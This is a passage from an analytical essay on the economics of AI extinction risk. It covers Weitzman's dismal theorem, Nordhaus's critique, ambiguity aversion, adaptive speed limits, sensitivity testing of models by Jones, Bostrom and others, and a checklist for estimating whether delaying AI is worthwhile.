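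Leaving AI welfare out of estimates limited to present people is reasonable as long as few existing AI systems are likely to have welfare. On the total view, leaving it out amounts to assuming that v is exactly 0, which no one who has offered a figure for v believes.

One informal exception is *Balancing safety and waste*, a rough draft model from the Effective Altruism Forum. Its user estimates how well a superintelligence's goals would match what is morally right, how well future human goals would, and how much AI would change people's power to act on their goals. The user then estimates how a policy, such as a boom in safety research, would change each of these. Scoring the morality of human goals separately avoids assuming that human control is always good, but all the scores are guesses.

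*Matthew Barnett's Shortform* calls favouring human values over AI values "largely arbitrary" from an impartial point of view. An analyst who disagrees can set v at 0, or count only human welfare, as long as they state that this is a moral choice.

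## Handling uncertainty about extreme losses

Every estimate so far averages over possible outcomes. An average is a poor guide if it depends mostly on the worst outcomes, because nobody has seen those happen and their probabilities are largely guesswork. Martin Weitzman (2009) formalized this worry in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, in a result he called the dismal theorem.

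### The dismal theorem

Suppose people want to know how far consumption might fall over the next two centuries. If the possible outcomes followed a bell curve with a known spread, extreme falls would be so unlikely that they would hardly affect the average. But people have to infer the spread from a limited number of studies, and the true spread could be much larger than they suggest. Averaging over all the possible spreads produces a heavy tail, in which extreme falls are rare but much more likely than a bell curve implies. More studies make the tail thinner but never remove it, because they mostly cover ordinary outcomes.

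With constant relative risk aversion (γ), the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Weitzman measures the size of a fall in consumption on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the value of an extra dollar grows exponentially with the size of the fall, while the probability of larger falls shrinks only like a power, such as 1/x^10. The value eventually grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected value of a guaranteed future dollar is infinite, and so is the price people should pay today for insurance that provides it.

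To keep the price of insurance finite, Weitzman set a floor on consumption, so low that reaching it is like dying, and linked it to the value of a statistical life. If γ is 2 and a life is worth 100 times a person's yearly consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption. If people each value the survival of civilisation at ten times that amount, the floor is 0.1%. For any given number of studies, the price rises without limit as the floor falls.

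A simplified example shows how much the floor matters. Let c be future consumption as a share of today's, and measure how bad an outcome is by 1/c, which corresponds to a γ of 2. Suppose that the probability density of c between 0 and 1 is 0.5c^(−0.5). There is then a 10% chance that consumption falls below 1% of today's level and a 1% chance that it falls below 0.01%. If D is the floor, the expected loss from outcomes above it is

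**∫ from D to 1 of 0.5c^(−0.5) × (1/c) dc = 1/√D − 1**

| Floor, share of today's consumption | Where the floor comes from | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | Level at which life stops being worth living in Jones's model at γ = 2 | 1.6 |
| 1% | Weitzman, with a life worth 100 times consumption | 9 |
| 0.1% | Weitzman, with 1,000 times consumption | 31 |
| 0.01% | A life worth 10,000 times consumption | 99 |
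| 0.002% | Minimum consumption in Growiec and Prettner's model | 216 |

The expected loss varies more than a hundredfold across the rows, although the probabilities are the same in each. Treating outcomes below the floor as if they were at the floor would at least double every figure without changing the pattern.

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, a pioneer of climate economics, agreed that extreme outcomes can matter a great deal but doubted that they often make the expected loss infinite. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. A year later, Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, reduced the argument to a contest between risk aversion and the thickness of the tail. If the chance that consumption falls below c is proportional to c^a, the expected loss is infinite only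 when

**γ ≥ 1 + a**

In the example, a is 0.5, so at a γ of 2 the loss grows without limit as the floor falls. At a γ of 1.25, the loss could never exceed 8, however low the floor.

Nordhaus then looked for heavy tails in economic history, using falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. His estimate of a was about 4.2 for falls of at least 15% and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. He reasoned that with an exponent of 3, γ would have to be at least 4 to make the price of insurance infinite, which is higher than economists normally observe. That threshold seems to be one too high, because his condition uses the exponent of the probability density, which is one lower than the exponent he estimated. With the correction, a γ of 3 is enough, a value included in Jones's tables. The evidence for the heaviest part of the tail is also thin, since the most extreme observations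 all come from Liberia. National collapses are also a weak guide to extinction, because they always leave survivors and other countries that can help.

Nordhaus's objection to infinite prices is stronger. Suppose that deflecting an asteroid would cost $10 trillion. The usual formula for risk aversion, with γ above 1, implies that people should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, just as health economists put a finite price on preventing a death. At $10 million a life, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. The United States should then pay the $10 trillion only if the asteroid had more than about a 0.3% chance of killing everyone.

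In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) replied that the large effect of changing the welfare formula supports his point that the standard results are fragile. A cap removes the infinity, but the answer then depends on the cap. Both arguments seem right, because no sensible policy can put an infinite price on a tiny risk, and nobody has a good way to measure what the finite price should be. Weitzman (2011), in a symposium that included articles by Nordhaus and the economist Robert Pindyck, again said that he cared more about the basic ideas than about technicalities.

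Nordhaus also offers a practical test of whether extreme events matter to a decision. A planner deciding how far from a fault line people may build can first ignore earthquakes that happen less than once a century, then only those that happen less than once in a thousand years, and so on. If the recommended distance levels off, the planner can ignore the rarer earthquakes. If it keeps growing, the decision depends on them.

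### Whether AI losses have a limit

The dismal theorem requires uncertainty about how bad an outcome could be. Uncertainty about how likely an AI catastrophe is does not by itself create a heavy tail. If the baseline risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, the expected loss is the same as for a known risk of 10%. When only present people count and nothing is worse than death, the loss in the worked case cannot exceed 8 billion lives, so the expected loss cannot either, even if we don't know how AI works.

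AI's benefits could have a heavy tail even for present people. Suppose that a successful AI has a 99% chance of giving everyone 1,400 more years of life and a 1% chance of giving them a million. The average is about 11,400 years, and almost nine-tenths of it comes from the 1% chance. Bostrom's launch-or-never threshold would rise from 97.1% to 99.6%, but the break-even risk reduction for a two-year delay would stay at about 1.4 percentage points because the value of a long life cancels out of that comparison. Nordhaus similarly argues that if no policy can prevent the worst asteroid strikes, the losses from them should not affect the choice of policy.

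The total view has no such limit, because the loss grows with the length of the future. If a two-year delay lowered the AI risk by one in a million, it would save about 8,000 present lives in expectation and lose more than 100 million. With no discounting or background risk, the delay would be worthwhile if the future lasted a billion years but not if it lasted a million. The decision would depend on a guess about how long the future will last and on a probability too small for anyone to check.

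The 2-point reduction in the worked case does much better on Nordhaus's test. On the same assumptions, delay breaks even at a 0.18-point reduction if the future lasts only a thousand years, and longer futures strengthen the case for delay. The decision to delay therefore holds even if estimates of the future's value never converge.

One remedy for the problem of tiny probabilities is to cap the loss assigned to extinction. If the cap valued all future lives together at ten times the lives of everyone now alive, the break-even figure for the delay would be about 0.12 points. A cap of a hundred times would lower it to about 0.013. Another remedy is to ignore any probability below some cut-off, such as one in a million. The cut-off has to apply to the total risk, because otherwise an analyst could make a 1% risk disappear by dividing it into 20,000 separate causes.

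### Several catastrophes at once

In *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the text of the Giblin lecture mentioned earlier, the economist and Australian government minister Andrew Leigh summarises work by Pindyck and Ian Martin on how economists should value disasters. According to Leigh, they show that disasters can reduce welfare much more than the expected loss of consumption suggests, especially when the estimate also includes lost lives.

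When a society faces several possible catastrophes, money spent on preventing one is no longer available for preventing the others. Suppose there are five independent dangers, each with a 3% chance of killing everyone, and removing any one of them costs 10% of today's consumption every year. The table uses Jones's value of life at a γ of 2, which makes a year at today's consumption worth 6.

| Dangers removed | Consumption left | Chance of survival | Expected value of a year |
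|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 86% | 5.15 |
| 1 | 90% | 89% | 5.21 |
| 2 | 80% | 91% | 5.25 |
| 3 | 70% | 94% | 5.24 |
| 4 | 60% | 97% | 5.17 |
| 5 | 50% | 100% | 5.00 |

Each of the five projects is worthwhile on its own, but society should carry out only two of them, and carrying out all five is worse than doing nothing. A hundred small projects that each cost 0.5% of consumption and remove a 0.15% risk would also be worthwhile individually, but carrying out all of them would do harm.

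Valuing safety measures separately is a problem for AI spending if the budget is large. Someone who accepts Jones's figure of 15.8% of GDP for AI safety has to consider how much is left for preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley's whole list of measures would cost less than 0.2% of GDP a year, so valuing them separately does little harm.

### Planning for the worst case

Leigh treats extinction as Knightian uncertainty, meaning that nobody can put reliable odds on it. Insurers know that about 1 house in 300 has a fire each year, but no such record exists for human extinction. Leigh would keep cost-benefit analysis because it makes people consider the size of the loss. He would also give prevention more weight when the odds are unclear, since nobody can learn from extinction and try again. He warns that official estimates of the risk may be too low and that there may be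 dangers nobody has imagined yet.

This advice is easier to apply to safety research than to a pause. Estimates of AI risk could be too high as well as too low, and unforeseen dangers could also arise during a delay, so uncertainty alone does not show which choice is the cautious one.

Economists call the dislike of acting on unknown odds ambiguity aversion. Lashkari suggests adding it to Jones's models through a worst-case rule. The planner lists every set of probabilities that seems plausible, finds the worst result each action could have under them, and chooses the action whose worst result is best.

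In the worked case, suppose the baseline risk could be anywhere from 1% to 50% and a two-year delay would remove a fifth of it. The worst result is 4.0 billion expected survivors for launching now and 4.7 billion for waiting. The rule therefore favours delay, even though delay would lose 103 million lives if the risk were really 1%.

The rule can just as easily favour a launch. Gan found that some ways of slowing down raise the risk, for example by letting a rival catch up. If the planner adds a scenario in which the delay raises a 50% risk to 60%, the worst result of waiting falls to about 3.2 billion survivors, and launching now looks better. If the list includes a scenario in which everyone dies whatever the planner does, all actions tie and the rule cannot choose between them. The rule's result therefore depends on the choice of scenarios, just as the dismal theorem's result depends on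 the floor.

A milder rule takes a weighted average of the expected result and the worst one. With the original figures of 10% and 8%, and the rival scenario as the worst case, the planner would switch from waiting to launching once the worst case got more than about 5.5% of the weight. Even a little ambiguity aversion can reverse a close decision, and may make the planner less cautious.

Weitzman thought the dismal theorem might make a separate allowance for ambiguity unnecessary, because ordinary expected-value calculations already give great weight to extreme losses whose probabilities are unknown. That is true only when the possible loss has no upper limit, not when it is limited to the death of everyone now alive.

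### Learning before launching

Worst-case rules treat knowledge as fixed, but people may learn more about a danger before they have to accept it. Lashkari points out that the decision to adopt AI and the information about its dangers develop together, and cites a 2024 paper by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman on regulating transformative technologies. In that kind of model, society learns about a technology over time and can adjust how much of it to adopt.

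Learning more about a risk is valuable only if it could change a decision. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the launch risk is 5% and a 20% chance that it is 30%, for an average of 10%, and that tests could show which is true. For a planner who would accept a risk of up to 16%, the threshold found earlier with Jones's value of life and a γ of 1.5, finding that the risk is 30% would stop the launch. Knowing the true risk in advance would be worth as much to this planner as lowering the risk by 2.8 percentage points. For a planner with Bostrom's 97% threshold who is choosing between launching and never launching, the tests would be worth nothing, because the launch would go ahead either way. They would be valuable to that planner only if waiting longer could make the system safer.

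In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that decides how fast to expand a technology that may turn out to be good or bad. People can learn which it is by waiting, which postpones the benefits, or by using the technology on a larger scale, which is risky because they cannot undo the expansion. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it may care less about the harm to others or gain more from success.

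Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit. The regulator sets a maximum scale for the technology in each period, adjusting it as evidence arrives, and the firm chooses freely below it. They prove that no other rule, including a tax, guarantees society a better result across everything the firm might know or want. If a firm that is more willing to take risks than society still chooses to go slower than the limit, its reasons for caution apply even more strongly to society, so the regulator doesn't need to push it to go faster. The speed limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway. If the regulator did have such a reason, a firm might press ahead in the hope that the regulator would give in.

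The guarantee covers uncertainty about what the firm knows and wants, but not about how dangerous the technology is. To set the limit, the regulator still needs its own estimate of the chance that the technology is bad, how much harm it would do and how quickly evidence will arrive. A regulator that put the risk at 1% and one that put it at 50% would both have a robust rule, but their limits would be very different. The model also has only one firm, so it leaves out rivals that face no limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo accept that it remains an open question where to set the limits, who should decide, and how to monitor and enforce them.

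They also write that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from expanding them. This record is good evidence about ordinary harms but very weak evidence about extinction. Suppose someone in 2023 gave a 50% probability to AI carrying no risk of extinction and 50% to it carrying a 1% risk each year. Three years without extinction should lower the second probability only to about 49%.

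## Reporting and stress-testing the result

Readers can't tell from a single answer, such as a break-even risk reduction of 1.4 percentage points, which of its inputs are worth arguing about. Analysts therefore show how the answer changes when the inputs do. They have several common ways to do this, and each leaves something out.

### What each kind of test leaves out

Most papers change one input at a time. This makes the results easy to read but, as with Jones's budgets, it can hide the effect of changes made together. In the worked case, a discount rate of 0.3% raises the break-even figure from 1.4 to 1.9 points, and a background risk of 0.1% a year raises it to 1.55. The delay removes 2 points, so it passes under either change alone. If both changes apply, the break-even figure is 2.1 points and the delay fails.

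Changing one assumption at a time also tends to leave the formula itself unchanged. Bostrom did test his formula for risk aversion over years of life by replacing it with another common one. The two usually give similar waits before launch. But if a baseline risk of 50% falls by 1% a year, the best wait is one to seven years under the main formula, depending on γ, and zero under the alternative.

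A grid varies two inputs together. Bostrom combines seven baseline risks with seven speeds of safety progress, some of which he concedes may be unrealistically extreme. With a 3% discount rate, launching immediately is the best choice in 13 of the 49 cells. That share depends on how he spaced the rows and columns, so it isn't the probability that launching immediately is right. The results also depend on the inputs that a grid holds fixed. His grids for discounting, quality of life and risk aversion all use a yearly death rate of 2.5%, more than three times the actual rate.

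A threshold curve marks where the decision changes. Jones draws one for the two inputs that describe how well safety spending works, and shades the combinations that justify spending at least 0.5% of GDP a year. With his model's units corrected and a baseline risk of 10%, some spending becomes worthwhile when a full year's GDP would remove about 15% of the removable risk, if half the risk is removable. If only a fifth is removable, a year's GDP has to remove about 34% of it. The curve doesn't show how likely each side of the line is, or how little a planner just beyond the line would lose by spending nothing.

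Analysts can also report risk and cost separately, as Gan does with the probability of catastrophe and the lost value of AI services. This avoids putting a price on lives, but readers then have to decide how much lost value to accept for each percentage point of risk reduction.

### What a simulated average means

A simulation draws many inputs at random from ranges the analyst chose and reports the spread of answers, so the average depends on those ranges. Jones's mean best budget more than doubled when he widened the range of baseline risks, though he had learned nothing new about AI. He also assumes that the share of the risk that money can remove is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%, but no data support this or any other distribution.

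The result depends on how probability is spread within a range, as well as on the range's endpoints. Suppose the baseline risk lies between 0.01% and 10%. If every value is equally likely, the average is 5%. If every order of magnitude is equally likely, the average is about 1.4%. The optimal spending in Jones's corrected model is 8.3% of GDP a year at a 5% risk and nothing at a 1.4% risk.

The average of the best budgets under different inputs also differs from the best budget for someone who doesn't know which inputs are right. Suppose the risk is 5%, and spending is equally likely to be useless or to work as well as in Jones's main case. The best budget is zero if spending is useless and 8.3% of GDP if it works, which average about 4%. But a planner who has to choose before finding out should spend about 0.6%, because the expected benefit of every dollar is half what it is in Jones's main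 case.

Simulations can also mislead if they draw correlated inputs independently. If AI is very hard to make safe, the baseline risk is probably high and two years of research probably remove little of it. The table shows the worked case with two equally likely worlds. In every row, the baseline risk averages 10% and the share of it that the delay removes averages 20%.

| How the inputs are linked | Share removed if the risk is 2% | Share removed if the risk is 18% | Expected lives saved by the delay |
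|---|---|---|---|
| No link | 20% | 20% | 50 million |
| Dangerous AI is harder to fix | 35% | 5% | −45 million |
| Dangerous AI is easier to fix | 5% | 35% | 144 million |

Jones varies each input independently within its own range, so his simulations correspond to the first row. An analyst who has no evidence about how the inputs are linked should report all three rows.

### Moral inputs side by side

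Averaging is harder to defend for moral inputs, because the result depends on what the analyst averages. Suppose an analyst gives equal weight to the person-affecting view and the undiscounted total view with a billion-year future. The break-even figure for the two-year delay is 1.4 points on the first view and two in a billion on the second. Averaging those figures gives 0.7 points. With the same weights, averaging the value at stake first and then calculating the break-even figure gives about four in a billion, because the stakes are so much larger on the total view.

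A reader who sees only one of these averages can't recover the two original answers. It is better to report a result for each view, and to add the average and its method if a decision-maker wants a single number. Jones does something like this in his simulations. He separately reports a mean best budget that counts only present people and another, 18.4% of GDP, that also counts one future generation. But he keeps γ at 2 and the discount rate at 1% in every simulation, so the spread of his results doesn't reflect disagreement about either.

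Interactive tools let readers supply their own moral inputs. The research organisation Rethink Priorities has built a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, in which users change the assumptions behind projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk and rerun the simulation. Its "moral parliament" tool divides a budget according to the weight a user gives to different ethical views. Both tools compare projects a donor might fund, so neither estimates the best date to launch AI. The draft model *Balancing safety and waste* comes closer to AI policy, but a simple spreadsheet of the break-even formula, with cells for the weight on future lives and the discount rate, would be more useful for judging a pause.

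### What official guidance asks for

In the United States, the 2003 version of Circular A-4 tells agencies to test how plausible changes in assumptions affect their results. For rules with yearly effects of $1 billion or more, it requires a formal analysis with probabilities. If scientific uncertainty is too great for that, agencies may present separate scenarios without saying how likely each is. The circular also recommends a break-even calculation when an important benefit has no reliable estimate, and it says results should be reproducible.

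The UK's Green Book calls for "switching values", which show how much an input would have to change for a different option to become the best. It suggests simulation when several inputs are uncertain, and it directs analysts to correct for the tendency to underestimate costs and delays.

This guidance covers government proposals, and none of the AI models discussed here was written to satisfy it. It is still a fair standard for them, since even a third of 1% of US GDP is about a hundred times the $1 billion threshold. Jones comes closest to meeting the American requirement, with a simulation and a condition for zero spending. Gan's finding that safety research must be at least 57% as productive as the fitted value is effectively a switching value, as is Shulman and Thornley's estimate that $10 billion of AI safety spending pays for itself if it lowers the risk by 1 in 65,000. Growiec and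 Prettner report thresholds for several values of γ but put no probabilities on their scenarios.

The circular's option to present separate scenarios suits AI better than its requirement for probabilities. A probability distribution for the effect of a pause would be mostly guesses, and readers might take its precision for evidence. The circular's instruction to report results at both 3% and 7% discount rates is also a good model for moral inputs, even if those two rates are poor choices for AI.

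### Checking other people's models

Extending a model can reveal more than changing its inputs. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* questioned Jones's assumption that the economy doesn't grow when the risky AI is off, and let it grow by 2% a year instead. With 10% growth from AI, a 1% yearly risk and γ just above 1, the best length of time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15. With a γ of 2 or 3 and an ordinary discount rate, the planner never switches the AI on, because it adds only 8 percentage points of growth and people have more to lose in a growing economy.

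Including ordinary growth also makes the discount rate matter. In Jones's original model, the best running time doesn't depend on the discount rate, as Markus Academy (2023), a Princeton webinar series, noted in its summary of one of his talks. Varying the rate in that model would therefore make it look irrelevant. With ordinary growth included and γ at 1, a planner with a 4% discount rate would run the AI for 15 years, one with a 2% rate would run it for 10, and one with a 1% rate would not run it at all.

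Houlden then added pauses. In one version, a six-month pause lowers the AI's yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, and the AI brings 30% growth. The pause helped only if γ was low and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell by the larger amount. The biggest gain was 3.27% of the value of the future. In another version, the planner chooses how long to pause, and the risk falls by about 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. In the original results, the best choice at the higher values of γ was not to pause.

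That last result came from the code error that Houlden corrected in August 2025. The code had stopped at local optima, which were better than similar choices but not the best available. For example, with γ at 2, a 2% discount rate and risk that falls by 10% a year, a five-year pause raises welfare by 0.6% compared with no pause, a ten-year pause raises it by 0.9%, and the best pause lasts about 14 years. Calculating welfare for a handful of pause lengths would have exposed the mistake. Houlden left the old table in the article below the correction, so anyone who copies the table without reading the notice will repeat the error.

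A reader of Bostrom's paper rebuilt his timing model from the equations in its appendix and found a mistake in the main table. For a baseline risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, the table gave a best wait of 14.3 years, but the correct figure is about 31.4. The 14.3 figure is correct for a baseline of 80%, so it was probably copied from the neighbouring cell. Readers could have caught the mistake without any code, because people in Bostrom's model wait until the risk falls to a fixed level, and going from 95% to 80% at 1% a year takes about 17 years. His tables with discounting show that 17-year gap between the two columns, but the main table did not.

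The same reader then tested the assumption that people care only about their own lives. If the baseline risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is eight months and life expectancy is 1,120 years. People willing to give up a tenth of those years for the sake of future generations could wait 11 years. Giving up a tenth lengthened every wait in the table by at least four years, so an immediate launch was no longer best in any case. Giving up half lengthened every wait by at least 28 years. Even then, people could expect to live more than 550 years if the baseline risk was 20% or less.

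The choice of a tenth or a half is arbitrary, and the reader acknowledged that the sacrifice achieves nothing if safety research makes no progress. But the exercise shows how little people lose by missing the best date, which a table of best dates does not show. In the 20% example, waiting five years instead of eight months reduces life expectancy by only 2.4% and lowers the risk at launch from about 19% to 12%. An analyst who reports a best date should also report the range of dates that are nearly as good.

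Outsiders can check a result only if its authors publish enough information. AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* describes an error in an earlier study of predictions about when advanced AI would arrive. The study had concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from other people's, but its public dataset had no column separating experts from non-experts. The study's authors had misread a column about how each person arrived at a prediction, and they agreed that this was a mistake.

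### The worked case in one table

Each row describes a change to the worked case and gives the resulting break-even risk reduction for a two-year delay. The last column shows whether a 2-point reduction is enough.

| Change from the worked case | Kind of input | Break-even | Delay worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view, future lasts a billion years | Both | Two in a billion | Yes |
| Total view, AI removes a background risk of 0.1% a year | Both | 0.18 points | Yes |
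| Total view, 25 billion future lives | Both | 0.3 | Yes |
| Total view, same background risk, world after an AI takeover worth half a human one | Both | 0.4 | Yes |
| A death in an AI catastrophe counts twice | Moral | 0.6 | Yes |
| AI prevents only half of ordinary deaths | Empirical | 0.7 | Yes |
| Baseline risk of 50% | Empirical | 0.75 | Yes |
| Years of life count, with γ at 0.5 | Both | 0.9 | Yes |
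| No change | – | 1.4 | Yes |
| AI removes a background risk of 0.1% a year | Empirical | 1.55 | Yes |
| Total view, same background risk, world after a takeover worth 0.9 of a human one | Both | 2.0 | Barely |
| Discount rate of 1% | Moral | 3.2 | No |
| Total view, discount rate of 2% | Moral | 3.6 | No |
| Death rate of 2.5% a year | Empirical | 4.5 | No |
| Discount rate of 7% | Moral | 14.6 | No |

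Without discounting, the figures range from about two in a billion to about 4.5 points. The 2.5% death rate is the only one of these inputs that current records rule out. If that row is removed, every remaining clear failure comes from discounting. But every answer in the last column depends on the assumed 2-point reduction, which has less evidence behind it than almost anything else in the table.

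The next table changes two inputs together, counting only present people. It gives the lowest baseline risk at which a two-year delay is worthwhile.

| Share of the risk that the delay removes | No discounting | 1% discount rate | 2% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 26% | 36% |
| 20% | 7% | 15% | 22% |
| 50% | 3% | 7% | 10% |

A discount rate of 1% raises the required baseline risk by 13 points if research removes a tenth of the risk, but by less than 4 points if it removes half. So an analyst can't say how much discounting matters without saying how well safety research works. In the worked case, adding a 1% discount rate means the delay is no longer worthwhile, but it becomes worthwhile again if research also removes half of the risk instead of a fifth.

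### Which inputs matter most

The order of importance differs between delay and spending. The ranking below reflects how far each input could plausibly move the decision.

| Rank | Two-year delay | Safety spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Points of risk the delay removes | Points of risk the first dollars remove |
| 2 | Discount rate | Baseline risk |
| 3 | Whether future people count | Price put on a life |
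| 4 | Baseline risk | Whether future people count |
| 5 | Share of ordinary deaths AI prevents | Discount rate |

The risk reduction comes first in both columns. Gan's estimates of how a year of delay changes risk range from a large fall to an increase, depending on the rule and the scenario. For spending, removing one point of risk costs more than 20 times as much on Jones's curve as in Shulman and Thornley's estimate.

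The discount rate matters more for delay than for spending because a delay postpones everything that follows the launch. For spending, cutting the rate from 7% to 2% raises the value of Shulman and Thornley's benefits by only about 60%. Whether future people count would matter most for delay if the planner didn't discount, but it hardly matters at rates of 2% or more. The delay column omits the price of a life because both sides of that comparison are in lives. Safety spending doesn't delay AI's medical benefits, so the spending column leaves out ordinary deaths.

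### A procedure for an estimate

1. Name the decision and describe what would happen without the policy, including the safety work and regulation that would go ahead anyway.
2. Define the catastrophe, and adjust any published forecast so that it covers the same event, the same period and the same assumptions about policy.
3. Calculate the break-even risk reduction before estimating the actual one, so that the estimate can't drift towards the answer the analyst wants.
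4. Estimate the risk reduction in parts, and include at least one scenario in which the policy backfires.
5. Count benefits and costs over the same period and in the same units, then check the total with a rough calculation per person.
6. Give a separate result for each moral view, with the discount rate stated.
7. Change the empirical inputs one at a time, then together. If a simulation is used, publish the ranges and say which inputs are linked.
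8. Change the structure of the model too, for example by adding ordinary growth or letting some of the danger arrive before launch.
9. Compare policies across the whole range, from no delay to a very long one, and ask someone else to rebuild the model from its description.

Some faults are visible without redoing any of the calculations:

- The benefits of survival run for a million years, but the costs of the policy stop when the pause ends.
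- The baseline risk is a published forecast, with no allowance for the policies that forecasters already expected.
- There is no break-even figure, so readers can't tell how wrong the risk reduction would have to be to change the decision.
- A simulated average appears without the ranges that produced it.
- One number combines several moral views, and the result for each view is missing.
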